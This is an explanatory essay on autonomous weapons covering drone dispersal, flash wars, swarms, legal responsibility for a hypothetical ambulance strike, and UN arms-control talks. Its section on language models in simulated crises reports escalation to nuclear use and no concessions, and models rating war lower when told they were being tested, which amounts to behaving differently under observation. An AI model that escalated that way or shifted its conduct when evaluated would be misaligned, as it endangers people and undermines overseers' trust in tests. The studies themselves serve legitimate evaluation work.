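enemy drones destroyed per drone sent = p × m

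An attacker destroys more drones than it loses if p × m is greater than 1, where p is the chance that one drone destroys its target and m is the number of enemy drones stored there. If p is 10 percent and the target is a warehouse with 500 drones, each drone sent destroys 50 on average, provided that the attacker doesn't waste drones on warehouses it has already hit. If the defender instead keeps its drones in vans, four to a van, each drone sent destroys only 0.4 on average, and the attacker loses more drones than it destroys.

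Where AI weapons are kept matters more than how many there are. Copying makes them easier to disperse, because every van can carry the same software as headquarters. A dispersed fleet could make war less likely, since a rival couldn't expect to destroy it in one attack. But dispersal also lets more people launch weapons and makes the weapons harder to recall.

Cheap drones can destroy weapons that cost far more. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks near several Russian air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. Some of the aircraft were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, so the attack isn't evidence that opportunities for such attacks start wars. But in a future crisis, a government that feared losing its bombers this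 way might use them early, although building shelters for them would be much cheaper and safer.

A robot army might also give less warning. Calling up reservists takes days, and foreign governments usually notice, while charged drones in shipping containers look like any other freight. Diplomats could therefore lose a chance to intervene. But mobilisation has its own dangers, as in 1914, when the timetables for calling up and moving armies helped push Europe's governments into war. The argument that drone stocks encourage first strikes relies mostly on reasoning like this and on comparisons with nuclear weapons, so it is weaker than the argument that drones make leaders more willing to use force.

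### Flash war

A flash war is fighting that escalates through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) compares this danger to stock-market crashes. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and regained most of the loss almost as quickly. A program was selling a very large order, and other traders' programs reacted by rapidly selling to one another. A five-second automatic pause in one market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

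Something similar could happen on a border where both sides let machines return fire. How far it went would depend on the strength of the responses as well as their speed. Suppose that every attack provokes an average of k attacks in reply. After n rounds of replies, a single shot has led to:

attacks in round n = kⁿ

Suppose one attack starts an exchange in which each attack provokes an average of k attacks in reply. The exchange soon dies out if k is 0.5, but if k is 1.5, the twentieth round of replies has more than 3,000 attacks. Machines that reply within 30 seconds would reach that round in ten minutes, while commanders who took an hour over each reply would have most of a day to call each other. Growth stops when the drones run out, so a bigger fleet can do more damage before the exchange ends. A defect shared by every copy could also set off such exchanges in many places at once.

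Governments might automate their responses even if they understood the danger. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre describes a trap in which each country gives machines more control to keep up with its rivals, until none can control the fighting well. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how his country should respond if enemy machines made faster decisions "even if they're bad". Scharre accepts that some defences, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles, already have to be automatic. The danger grows when militaries extend automation from protecting one ship to whole areas of war.

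The market comparison is imperfect, because some differences make fighting easier to contain and others make it harder. A trading program can act in milliseconds, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. Missiles and cyberattacks are much faster. A border clash also becomes a war only if governments send more forces, though they may have delegated that decision to machines too. But a stock exchange can halt all trading and reverse some of the damage, while rival armies have no common regulator and deaths can't be reversed. States could agree on similar halts, or program their weapons to answer an attack with no more than equal force, but each would have to trust the other's software.

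There is no well-documented case of a flash war. In Ukraine, where people still control most drones, the conditions for one barely exist. The danger depends on automation that armies have not yet adopted widely, so the lack of a flash war is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Asking language models about war

Even if people decide whether to go to war, they may ask an AI for advice. Several researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. These tests apply to possible AI advisers but not to drones, because a model built to recognise tanks isn't used to decide whether to invade.

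*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an influential early test, now mainly of historical interest, that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for nations in a simulated world, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took them at least occasionally. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models and found that better reasoning didn't prevent this behavior.

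Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, let the players interact for longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear-armed powers through 21 crises, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced its own and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The players had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

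At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with strategic nuclear threats or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
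| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's figure for all-out war is misleading. The model reached that level twice, and the accident rule caused both instances by making its choice more violent. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. More worryingly, no model used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The models had goals to pursue and leaders' personalities to play, and some of their instructions included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing its part well. GPT-5.2 was much more willing to escalate in games with a deadline, winning 75 percent of them and none of the games without one. But those with deadlines also used different crises, so Payne can't be sure how much of the change was due to the deadline.

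The models look more cautious in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

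Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include it. Payne found nuclear use in 95 percent of games, about twice that rate. His players faced an opponent who might attack them next, while Jensen and colleagues asked standalone questions.

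Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43 percent of the crisis cases. In 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Copies with identical weights can therefore give five commanders conflicting advice. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference doesn't necessarily show bias, since nuclear-armed states have different policies. The study had no human comparison group, and the models couldn't ask for more information, as a real adviser could.

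Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 21. Adding one sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average to about 7 and made every model less willing. The most important factor for 17 of the 20 models had been the likelihood of winning, but after the sentence was added, it was civilian deaths for 12 of them.

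Chupilkin notes that this doesn't prove deception, and the models may simply have followed an unusually direct sentence about what to prioritize. His questions also described each factor, such as economic cost, only as "high" or "low". Still, an army that tested an adviser openly and found it peaceful would have learned little about its advice in a war. Better tests would put the whole system through realistic exercises, repeat the questions many times and include experienced officers for comparison.

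### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because killing more people would no longer require more soldiers. An army needs thousands of soldiers to shoot a million people, and some may refuse, but a few people could launch a million autonomous drones. Russell also worries that such weapons could select victims by appearance and leave buildings intact, which might make leaders more willing to use them than nuclear weapons.

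Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, argued in 2020 that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He based this on the harm they could do and on their difficulty in telling civilians from soldiers. The United Nations adopted a definition in 1948 that names nuclear, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons and leaves room for future ones with comparable destructive effects. Under that definition, the argument depends on how many people a swarm could actually kill:

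deaths = drones launched × share that arrive × share that find a person × share of those attacks that kill

Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 drones at a city. A quarter get past the defences, 40 percent of those find someone before their batteries run out, and half of those attacks kill. This massacre would kill 500 people, far fewer than a nuclear bomb would. A million drones with the same success rate would kill 50,000, but the rate would probably fall as people took shelter.

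Delivery is a serious obstacle because a small attack drone may fly for only a quarter of an hour, so somebody has to bring it close to the target. Ukraine did this with trucks, but its operation used 117 drones and took about a year and a half to prepare. Moving 10,000 would take many more vehicles and people, any of whom might make a mistake or reveal the plan. Defenders can shoot down the carriers before they release their drones. Jamming is less useful against drones that need no radio link, but unlike a nuclear bomb, small drones have to find each victim separately, and walls and closed windows can keep many of them out.

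The difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians limits armies more than murderers. An army needs drones that attack enemy soldiers and spare its own, which is hard when both wear camouflage and hide. An attacker who doesn't care who dies can use much simpler software. Russell's argument is therefore more convincing for attacks on undefended civilians than for attacks on a prepared military. A swarm of a few hundred drones isn't comparable to a nuclear weapon, but hundreds of thousands might be if a state could deliver them.

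### The spread to armed groups

Armed groups already use drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from small commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, with a person steering each one. Yemen's Houthi movement has used long-range drones based on Iranian designs. The 2024 attack in Jordan showed that a single militia drone can draw a great power into fighting.

Copying would help armed groups that lack trained operators. A militia with few pilots could install one stolen model in every drone it owned. Once the file had spread, no government could take it back. Groups may not need to steal a model, because software that detects people in images is widely available. A government that gave finished weapons to an ally could also lose control of them, as often happens with rifles.

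Most groups would still struggle to acquire tens of thousands of drones, because they have to buy motors, batteries and explosives without attracting attention, then store and test the drones. Unless a state supplies them, they are more likely to send dozens. Attacks on particular people or on targets such as power stations don't require a huge swarm, and may be the greater danger for now. If several groups and their sponsors use the same model of drone, the victim may also retaliate against the wrong group or sponsor.

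### Is this an arms race?

In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons could start a global arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong term. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which competition drives two comparable rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast. Military spending normally grows by about 4 to 5 percent a year, but by more than 10 percent in an arms race. One estimate put US military spending on AI research and development in 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

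That figure is old, and spending is a poor measure of competition in cheap weapons. A million drones at $1,000 each cost $1 billion, about 0.14 percent of a $700 billion budget. Two countries could each go from a thousand drones to a million without noticeably increasing their total spending. Counting the weapons would be better, although it would miss improvements in their software.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that one state's efforts to protect itself can make others less secure. The term fits drones well because a country may build 100,000 to stop an invasion, but its neighbour can't be sure they will never cross the border. It also covers competition in speed, which can leave both sides worse off even if neither spends much more.

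Competition could also lead armies to skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Armies can therefore skip tests without a race, but a leader who believes there is one has another reason to do so.

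Ukraine and Russia are the clearest case of two countries trying to outbuild each other in drones. But they were already fighting, and countries at war have always tried to outproduce each other. Their competition is therefore better evidence of how mass replication affects a war already under way than of whether it makes war more likely.

### Replaceable losses and stalemate in Ukraine

Production changes how long an army can keep using drones. If it loses more than it builds, its stock lasts for:

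months = stock / (monthly losses − monthly production)

An army with 100,000 drones that loses 20,000 a month will run out in five months if it builds none. If it builds 15,000 a month, it can continue for 20 months, and if it builds 20,000, it never runs out. A small increase in production can therefore make a war last much longer, though it can also shorten the war if only one side achieves it.

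Ukraine and Russia both greatly increased their drone production in 2024 and 2025, and the front moved slowly. This was partly because drones could spot most tanks and large groups of infantry approaching the front, and each side could quickly replace the drones it lost. But minefields, trenches and artillery also slowed movement, and the front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, before either side was building millions of drones. The First World War, fought by conscripts rather than robots, also produced a long stalemate.

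The war in Ukraine is poor evidence for the idea that replacing soldiers with machines removes the human pressure to end a war. Both armies use mass-produced drones but still lose people in huge numbers, and Russia has kept fighting despite its losses. Ground robots spare some soldiers from carrying supplies, but infantry still hold most of the line. The war is therefore not evidence of how long governments would fight if the casualties stopped.

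Replaceable weapons also make factories more important targets. In April 2024, Ukrainian drones hit the industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds its version of the Shahed drone, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and injured people in a dormitory. An army that can't exhaust the enemy's supply of weapons at the front has a strong reason to attack the factories that replace them, and many of the workers there are civilians.

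A longer war isn't always the worse outcome. Without drones, Ukraine might have run short of soldiers and shells and lost much more territory. That would have ended some of the fighting sooner but put more people under occupation.

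## Who is responsible for what a copy does?

A long war fought with copied weapons will kill some people whom nobody had a right to attack, and their families will want someone to answer for it. Suppose an army has 2,000 drones that search an assigned area for military trucks and attack them without further approval. In January the enemy paints its trucks white, so the developer retrains the model on pictures of white trucks. The retrained model finds 90 percent of the white trucks in tests, but nobody tests it on ambulances. On Monday a colonel at the defence ministry approves the update. On Thursday, copies of the model attack clearly marked ambulances at 9:10 in the northern brigade's sector, at 9:30 in the central brigade's and at 15:00 in the southern brigade's, killing nine people in total.

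There are several candidates for responsibility:

- the operators, one in each brigade, who marked the search areas and launched the drones
- the three brigade commanders, who ordered the missions
- the colonel, who approved the update
- the developer, which chose the training images
- the state, which owns the drones and employs everyone above except the developer

None of them wanted to hit an ambulance, and each can point to somebody else on the list.

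### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because nobody controlled or foresaw what the machine did. The idea comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who was thinking mostly of civilian machines. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. His argument runs roughly like this:

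1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the user or the maker has that control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so neither the user nor the maker can predict what it will do.
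4. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

The third premise doesn't fit the ambulance case. The drones' weights stayed the same from Monday to Thursday, so anyone could have shown the model pictures of ambulances in snow before it flew. Matthias also says people lose control of a neural network because they can't read what it has learned, but a test would have been enough here.

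Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it. An army owes its enemies that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.
2. The designers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if the machine makes choices they couldn't predict.
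3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer.
5. Using such machines in war is therefore wrong.

The dispute is mainly about the third premise. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the commander is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine acts for reasons of its own, as when an aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. The model in the ambulance case had no such reasons. It misclassified white vehicles, so by Sparrow's test the people who sent it are still responsible.

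Some critics doubt that a machine of the kind Sparrow describes could exist. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) separates the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle from practical worries about their spread and abuse. He later argued that an autonomous weapon is either a product of human decisions, in which case people are responsible, or a genuine agent. Sparrow's best answer is the child soldier, who makes real choices that the commander doesn't control but can't bear full responsibility for them. This shows that an in-between case is possible, but a target-recognition model is far from being one.

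Copying makes it even harder to treat the machine as the culprit. An army could scrap the drone that hit the northern ambulance, but 1,999 others would have the same weights. Withdrawing the model from all of them would be sensible, but as a repair rather than a punishment. Companies have tried to shift blame onto software before. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

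### Who could have prevented the attacks?

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of this debate, distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the weapon to commit a crime, for instance by programming it to attack civilians. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm that nobody intended, and nobody was careless. The ambulance case falls between the two. Nobody intended the attacks, but it was careless to approve a model for use on snowy roads without checking how it responded to white ambulances.

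Many replies to Sparrow place responsibility on the decision to use the weapon. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not from the technology. Commanders who can't explain when and why a system is reliable haven't earned the right to delegate lethal action to it. This is a good standard for the colonel, who could have ordered another week of tests. It is harder on the northern commander, because the ministry had approved the model she received and a brigade can't retest every update itself. Oimann similarly argues that it would be unfair to blame commanders merely for their place in the hierarchy, and that it is hard to say how much they should know about a system that others trained.

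The chain of command may still help. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that it already offers a way to distribute responsibility for what these weapons do. Filler gives the example of a naval captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her anyway, because command and responsibility go together. But losing a command is very different from going to prison, and an army can reasonably remove a commander for failures that don't make her a criminal.

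Oimann argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out, so one person's part doesn't shrink because others were careless too. That seems right in this case. The developer left ambulances out of its checks and the colonel didn't ask about them, and either could have prevented all nine deaths.

Another reply is that some of these deaths are accidents. Simpson and Müller compare a weapon to a bridge. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. The comparison doesn't help the colonel, because the army never decided how often its drones could acceptably mistake an ambulance for a truck, or checked that they met such a standard.

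Others think the main problem is evidence. The legal scholar Dan Saxon suggests that recordings from autonomous drones might even make individual guilt easier to prove. Oimann rightly objects that finding the cause of a harm doesn't settle who deserves blame. But in this case most of the doubt is about facts, such as who saw the test results and who decided to skip the ambulances. If the army had those facts and wanted to assign blame, it could do so fairly easily.

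Responsibility could still be hard to assign if careful people tested the model thoroughly but missed a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The philosopher John Danaher warns of a "retribution gap" in such cases, where people want to punish someone but no one is a suitable target. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* connects the dispute to an older one about how much feelings such as resentment should count in judging responsibility. An army under public pressure may punish whoever was nearest, probably a junior operator.

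### Would anyone have committed a war crime?

Criminal law leaves a serious gap in the ambulance case, because carelessness is rarely enough for a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to *intentionally* direct attacks against medical vehicles that carry a protective emblem such as the red cross. To be guilty, a person must mean to carry out the attack and know what the target is. They need not want the consequences, as long as they know that these will follow in the ordinary course of events. The northern operator expected her drones to attack trucks, so she did not commit this crime.

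This gap existed before autonomous weapons. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but prosecuted nobody for a war crime, on the grounds that the crew hadn't known they were firing at a hospital. Machines could make such outcomes more common. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the machine carries out the attack but can't form criminal intent, and that the time between authorisation and attack lets commanders deny knowing what it would do. Prosecutors can still pursue people for what they knew when they approved or launched the weapon, so a related argument in *Warfare* (2026) goes too far in claiming that criminal law then loses its power to encourage responsible use.

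The colonel's knowledge is therefore crucial. Suppose a test had shown the model marking ambulances as trucks, and he approved it anyway because an offensive was about to start. That would be reckless, because he would have known of a serious risk and taken it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while ICC judges have generally read their statute as requiring more. He might avoid conviction at the ICC and still be tried in a national court for manslaughter or dereliction of duty, which don't require him to have intended the deaths.

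Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. Under the ICC's statute, a military commander is liable only if she had effective control over the forces involved and knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes. She must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for investigation.

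The doctrine is hard to apply to the morning attacks because it requires a crime by someone other than the commander. The operators committed no crime, and a drone can't commit one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs. The doctrine would matter more if an operator launched a drone towards an ambulance, knowing that the model attacked ambulances, and the commander let it happen.

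### Why the state can be liable when nobody is guilty

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Neither condition requires finding a guilty individual. An army is part of the state, so what it does with its drones counts as the state's conduct. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) observes that neither condition depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act.

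Armies must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Approving the update without an ambulance test would be hard to reconcile with that duty, even if the state's lawyers argued that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches no rule. If the state did breach the duty, it would owe compensation even if no soldier was convicted. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed going further with "war torts", which would make states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons without proof of anyone's criminal guilt.

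Compensation can be hard to collect. Victims usually can't bring a claim before an international court and have to rely on their own government to do it. Foreign courts often refuse to judge what a state's armed forces did in war. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. Oimann points out that compensation also does little for a family that wants to see someone punished. A state may also accept responsibility internationally while keeping the records from its own parliament and public, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*.

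### Suing the manufacturer

The ambulance crews' families might prefer to sue the developer, which chose the training data and probably has money. They would face some of the obstacles that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes for digital harms in general. A claimant has to identify the responsible company, prove what it did, find a court willing to hear the case and then get the judgment enforced. In a war zone, the army that launched the drone may hold the main evidence.

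American law gives arms makers further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned because he couldn't open a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court shielded contractors from liability for design defects if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the product must have met them, and the contractor must have warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. The developer of the drone model might fail the first condition, since "find white trucks" isn't a precise specification for millions of weights. It would fail the third if it knew about the ambulances and didn't tell the government.

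Even then, the families could lose because the drones were fighting a war. Relatives of those killed on the Iranian airliner also sued companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims, holding that the makers owed no duty of care to people the military directs force against in combat.

Europe's new product liability directive is better for claimants in some ways. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. But the directive covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it is uncertain how courts would apply it to a weapon used abroad. Some lawyers favour strict liability, under which a claimant wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Blycha and colleagues warn that without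 a practical way to manage and insure the risk, strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents at all. That is a reasonable concern for ordinary software, but some discouragement might be desirable when the agents are used in weapons.

### What copying changes

Copying moves decisions from the battlefield to the developer's office and the ministry. If three human gunners had fired on three ambulances, investigators would have looked for three separate mistakes. Here, one choice of training images and one signature led to all three attacks. This should make the people behind those choices more careful, since courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it could prevent:

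a precaution is reasonable if B < n × p × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, n is the number of copies, p is the chance that each copy causes the harm without the precaution, and L is how bad the harm would be. Judges seldom calculate this literally, but the formula shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an ambulance in any month. A single drone would do so about once every 83 years, while 2,000 copies would average two attacks a month, so skipping a two-day test might be forgivable for the single drone but not for the fleet.

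#### Notice after the first attack

The last of the three similar ambulance attacks is much harder to excuse than the others. Suppose the northern brigade saw pictures of the burning ambulance and reported them at 10:00. Headquarters identified the model and warned every brigade at 11:00. The central brigade's drone had already attacked at 9:30, so its commander, like the northern one, had no warning before the attack. The southern commander read the warning and still launched her drones at 14:30, half an hour before the third attack.

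She can't say that nobody could have predicted it. Blycha and colleagues explain that in civil law, a person needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. They argue that deployers ought to know similar harm is possible because there are published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions. A warning about the same model is far more specific. The warning could also matter in criminal law. If she knew that ambulances were using the road and that the model attacked nearly every one it saw, a prosecutor could argue that she knew what would happen. If she thought the risk was small, she was reckless at most.

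Because copies share their faults, one report can put every commander, the colonel and the developer on notice at once. The developer should warn allied armies too if it has licensed the model to them.

This gives people an incentive not to look, because a commander who never reads incident reports could claim to have known nothing. The ICC's "should have known" standard helps because it also covers some commanders who failed to find out. Armies can help by sending warnings automatically and recording who received them, but a warning has to reach someone who can act on it. If jamming cut off the southern brigade at 10:30, its commander's position would be much closer to that of the other two.

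#### Which copy did it?

If two units were flying identical drones over the same valley and the attack destroyed the drone, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whose it was. This hardly affects the state's responsibility if both units belonged to the same army, but it matters a great deal for an operator facing trial. It also matters for the state if an ally, or an enemy with captured drones, was using the same model. Ukraine's arrangement with Britain could put one model into both countries' weapons.

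Civil courts have sometimes held defendants liable despite such uncertainty. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. A similar rule might help the ambulance crews' families if two careless units could each have launched the drone. The rule wouldn't help convict either operator, because a criminal court needs proof of what that person did.

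An army needs version records to manage updates, and these can fill much of the gap if it also logs where each drone flew, who launched it and who authorised the mission. Filler recommends logs that are hard to tamper with, but stresses that reconstructing a decision isn't the same as holding someone to account. For example, the colonel's superiors could have perfect records and still protect him.

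Copying also lets investigators rerun a decision, which they can't do with a human gunner. If the camera image and the right version of the model survive, they can run the same weights on the same picture and see whether it marks the ambulance as a truck again. They can then repeat the test with the old model to find out whether Monday's update caused the mistake. This works only if nobody has deleted the old versions, so an army that withdraws a faulty model should keep one sealed copy for investigators.

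### When does an updated weapon need a new legal review?

A legal weapons review might have caught the fault before anyone died. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, this means checking whether it can distinguish lawful targets from protected people and objects where the army plans to use it.

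Lawyers who approved the drones in the autumn would have seen tests of the old model. Was the January update a new weapon or just maintenance? The treaty doesn't mention software. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to these reviews, advised states to review existing weapons again after modifying them in a way that alters their function. Applied to copied AI soldiers, a sensible rule might look like this:

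| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| More drones of the same type, with the same weights and use | No |
| Same weights with a different camera | New tests, then a review if the mistakes change |
| Model retrained to find white trucks | Yes, at least of how it treats protected vehicles |
| Same weights in a new theatre | Yes, if the terrain or civilian vehicles differ from those already considered |
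| Cargo robot that receives a gun | Yes, because it is now a weapon |
| Model that keeps learning in the field | Yes, and lawyers should require fixed limits on learning, or forbid it |

Speed is the main difficulty. Ukrainian models need continuous updates, and an army can't wait months for legal review each time the enemy repaints its vehicles. Lawyers could approve a standard set of tests in advance, with many pictures of ambulances, buses and tractors in local conditions. An update that made no more mistakes than its predecessor could go out quickly, while a worse one would go back to the lawyers. The tests would have to be demanding, because if the fleet encountered 100 ambulances a day, a 1 percent error rate would mean about one attack on an ambulance every day.

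States agree more on the general principle than on how to apply it. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed the principle that people can't transfer accountability to machines. Filler cites a Chinese paper with a similar position, that humans must remain responsible for military AI. According to Oimann, the United States, Russia and Israel consider existing law sufficient.

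States differ in how they review new weapons. The United States hasn't joined Additional Protocol I but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior officials to approve some systems, and their approval doesn't automatically extend to a variant with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets. This limit comes closest to a rule for retrained and repurposed copies. Britain says it reviews weapons at several stages of procurement, and Sweden has had a dedicated review body since 1974. Only a minority of the protocol's more than 170 parties are known to have formal review procedures.

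These are mostly governments' descriptions of their own practice, and outsiders can rarely check them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* reports that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings, so the ambulance crews' families might never learn whether a lawyer had seen the updated model.

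## What rules limit copying and reuse, and could limits be verified?

A legal weapons review covers whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, not how many copies it plans to buy. The rest of the law also does little to limit numbers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so an army must tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties apply to attacks, and they don't limit how many copies of a lawful drone an army can own or stop it from reusing a drone it gets back. Numbers matter only indirectly, for example when a commander launches so many drones at once that nobody can take the precautions the law requires.

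No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The obvious place to add rules on them is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol.

### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts has spent years on the subject. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought progress was urgently needed. On 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. A week later, in den Bosch called this "monumental" at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting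 Parties*).

The group didn't publish the text at once, as Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reported. But an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the delegates' comments on later changes give a good idea of its content. (LAWS is the diplomats' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explained that the text defines an autonomous weapon by what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that a pilot normally steers would therefore be covered if it can also choose targets on its own. The definition seems to exclude a drone sent against a particular column of tanks that an officer has identified, but it includes one that searches an area for any tank.

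To preserve human control, the December draft says that states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements when a system operates autonomously. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the system in time or that it disables itself, and that it can't significantly change its own mission, including by learning while operating. The limit on engagements is the closest the draft comes to limiting copies. If it applies to each drone separately, an army could comply by launching 1,000 drones with one attack each. But the draft refers to restricting "the scale of the operation", which makes more sense if the limit covers the whole fleet.

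The draft also says states should review any modification after fielding that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets, or what effects they expect it to have. Retraining the model clearly counts, but moving an unaltered drone to a new theatre may not, even though its model may be less reliable in conditions unlike its training data. Another provision partly fills this gap by asking states to test weapons so that people understand their effects in different circumstances. The chair softened it on 3 September, saying that understanding is difficult to ensure. According to his account in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), states now have to ensure only that the effects *can* be understood.

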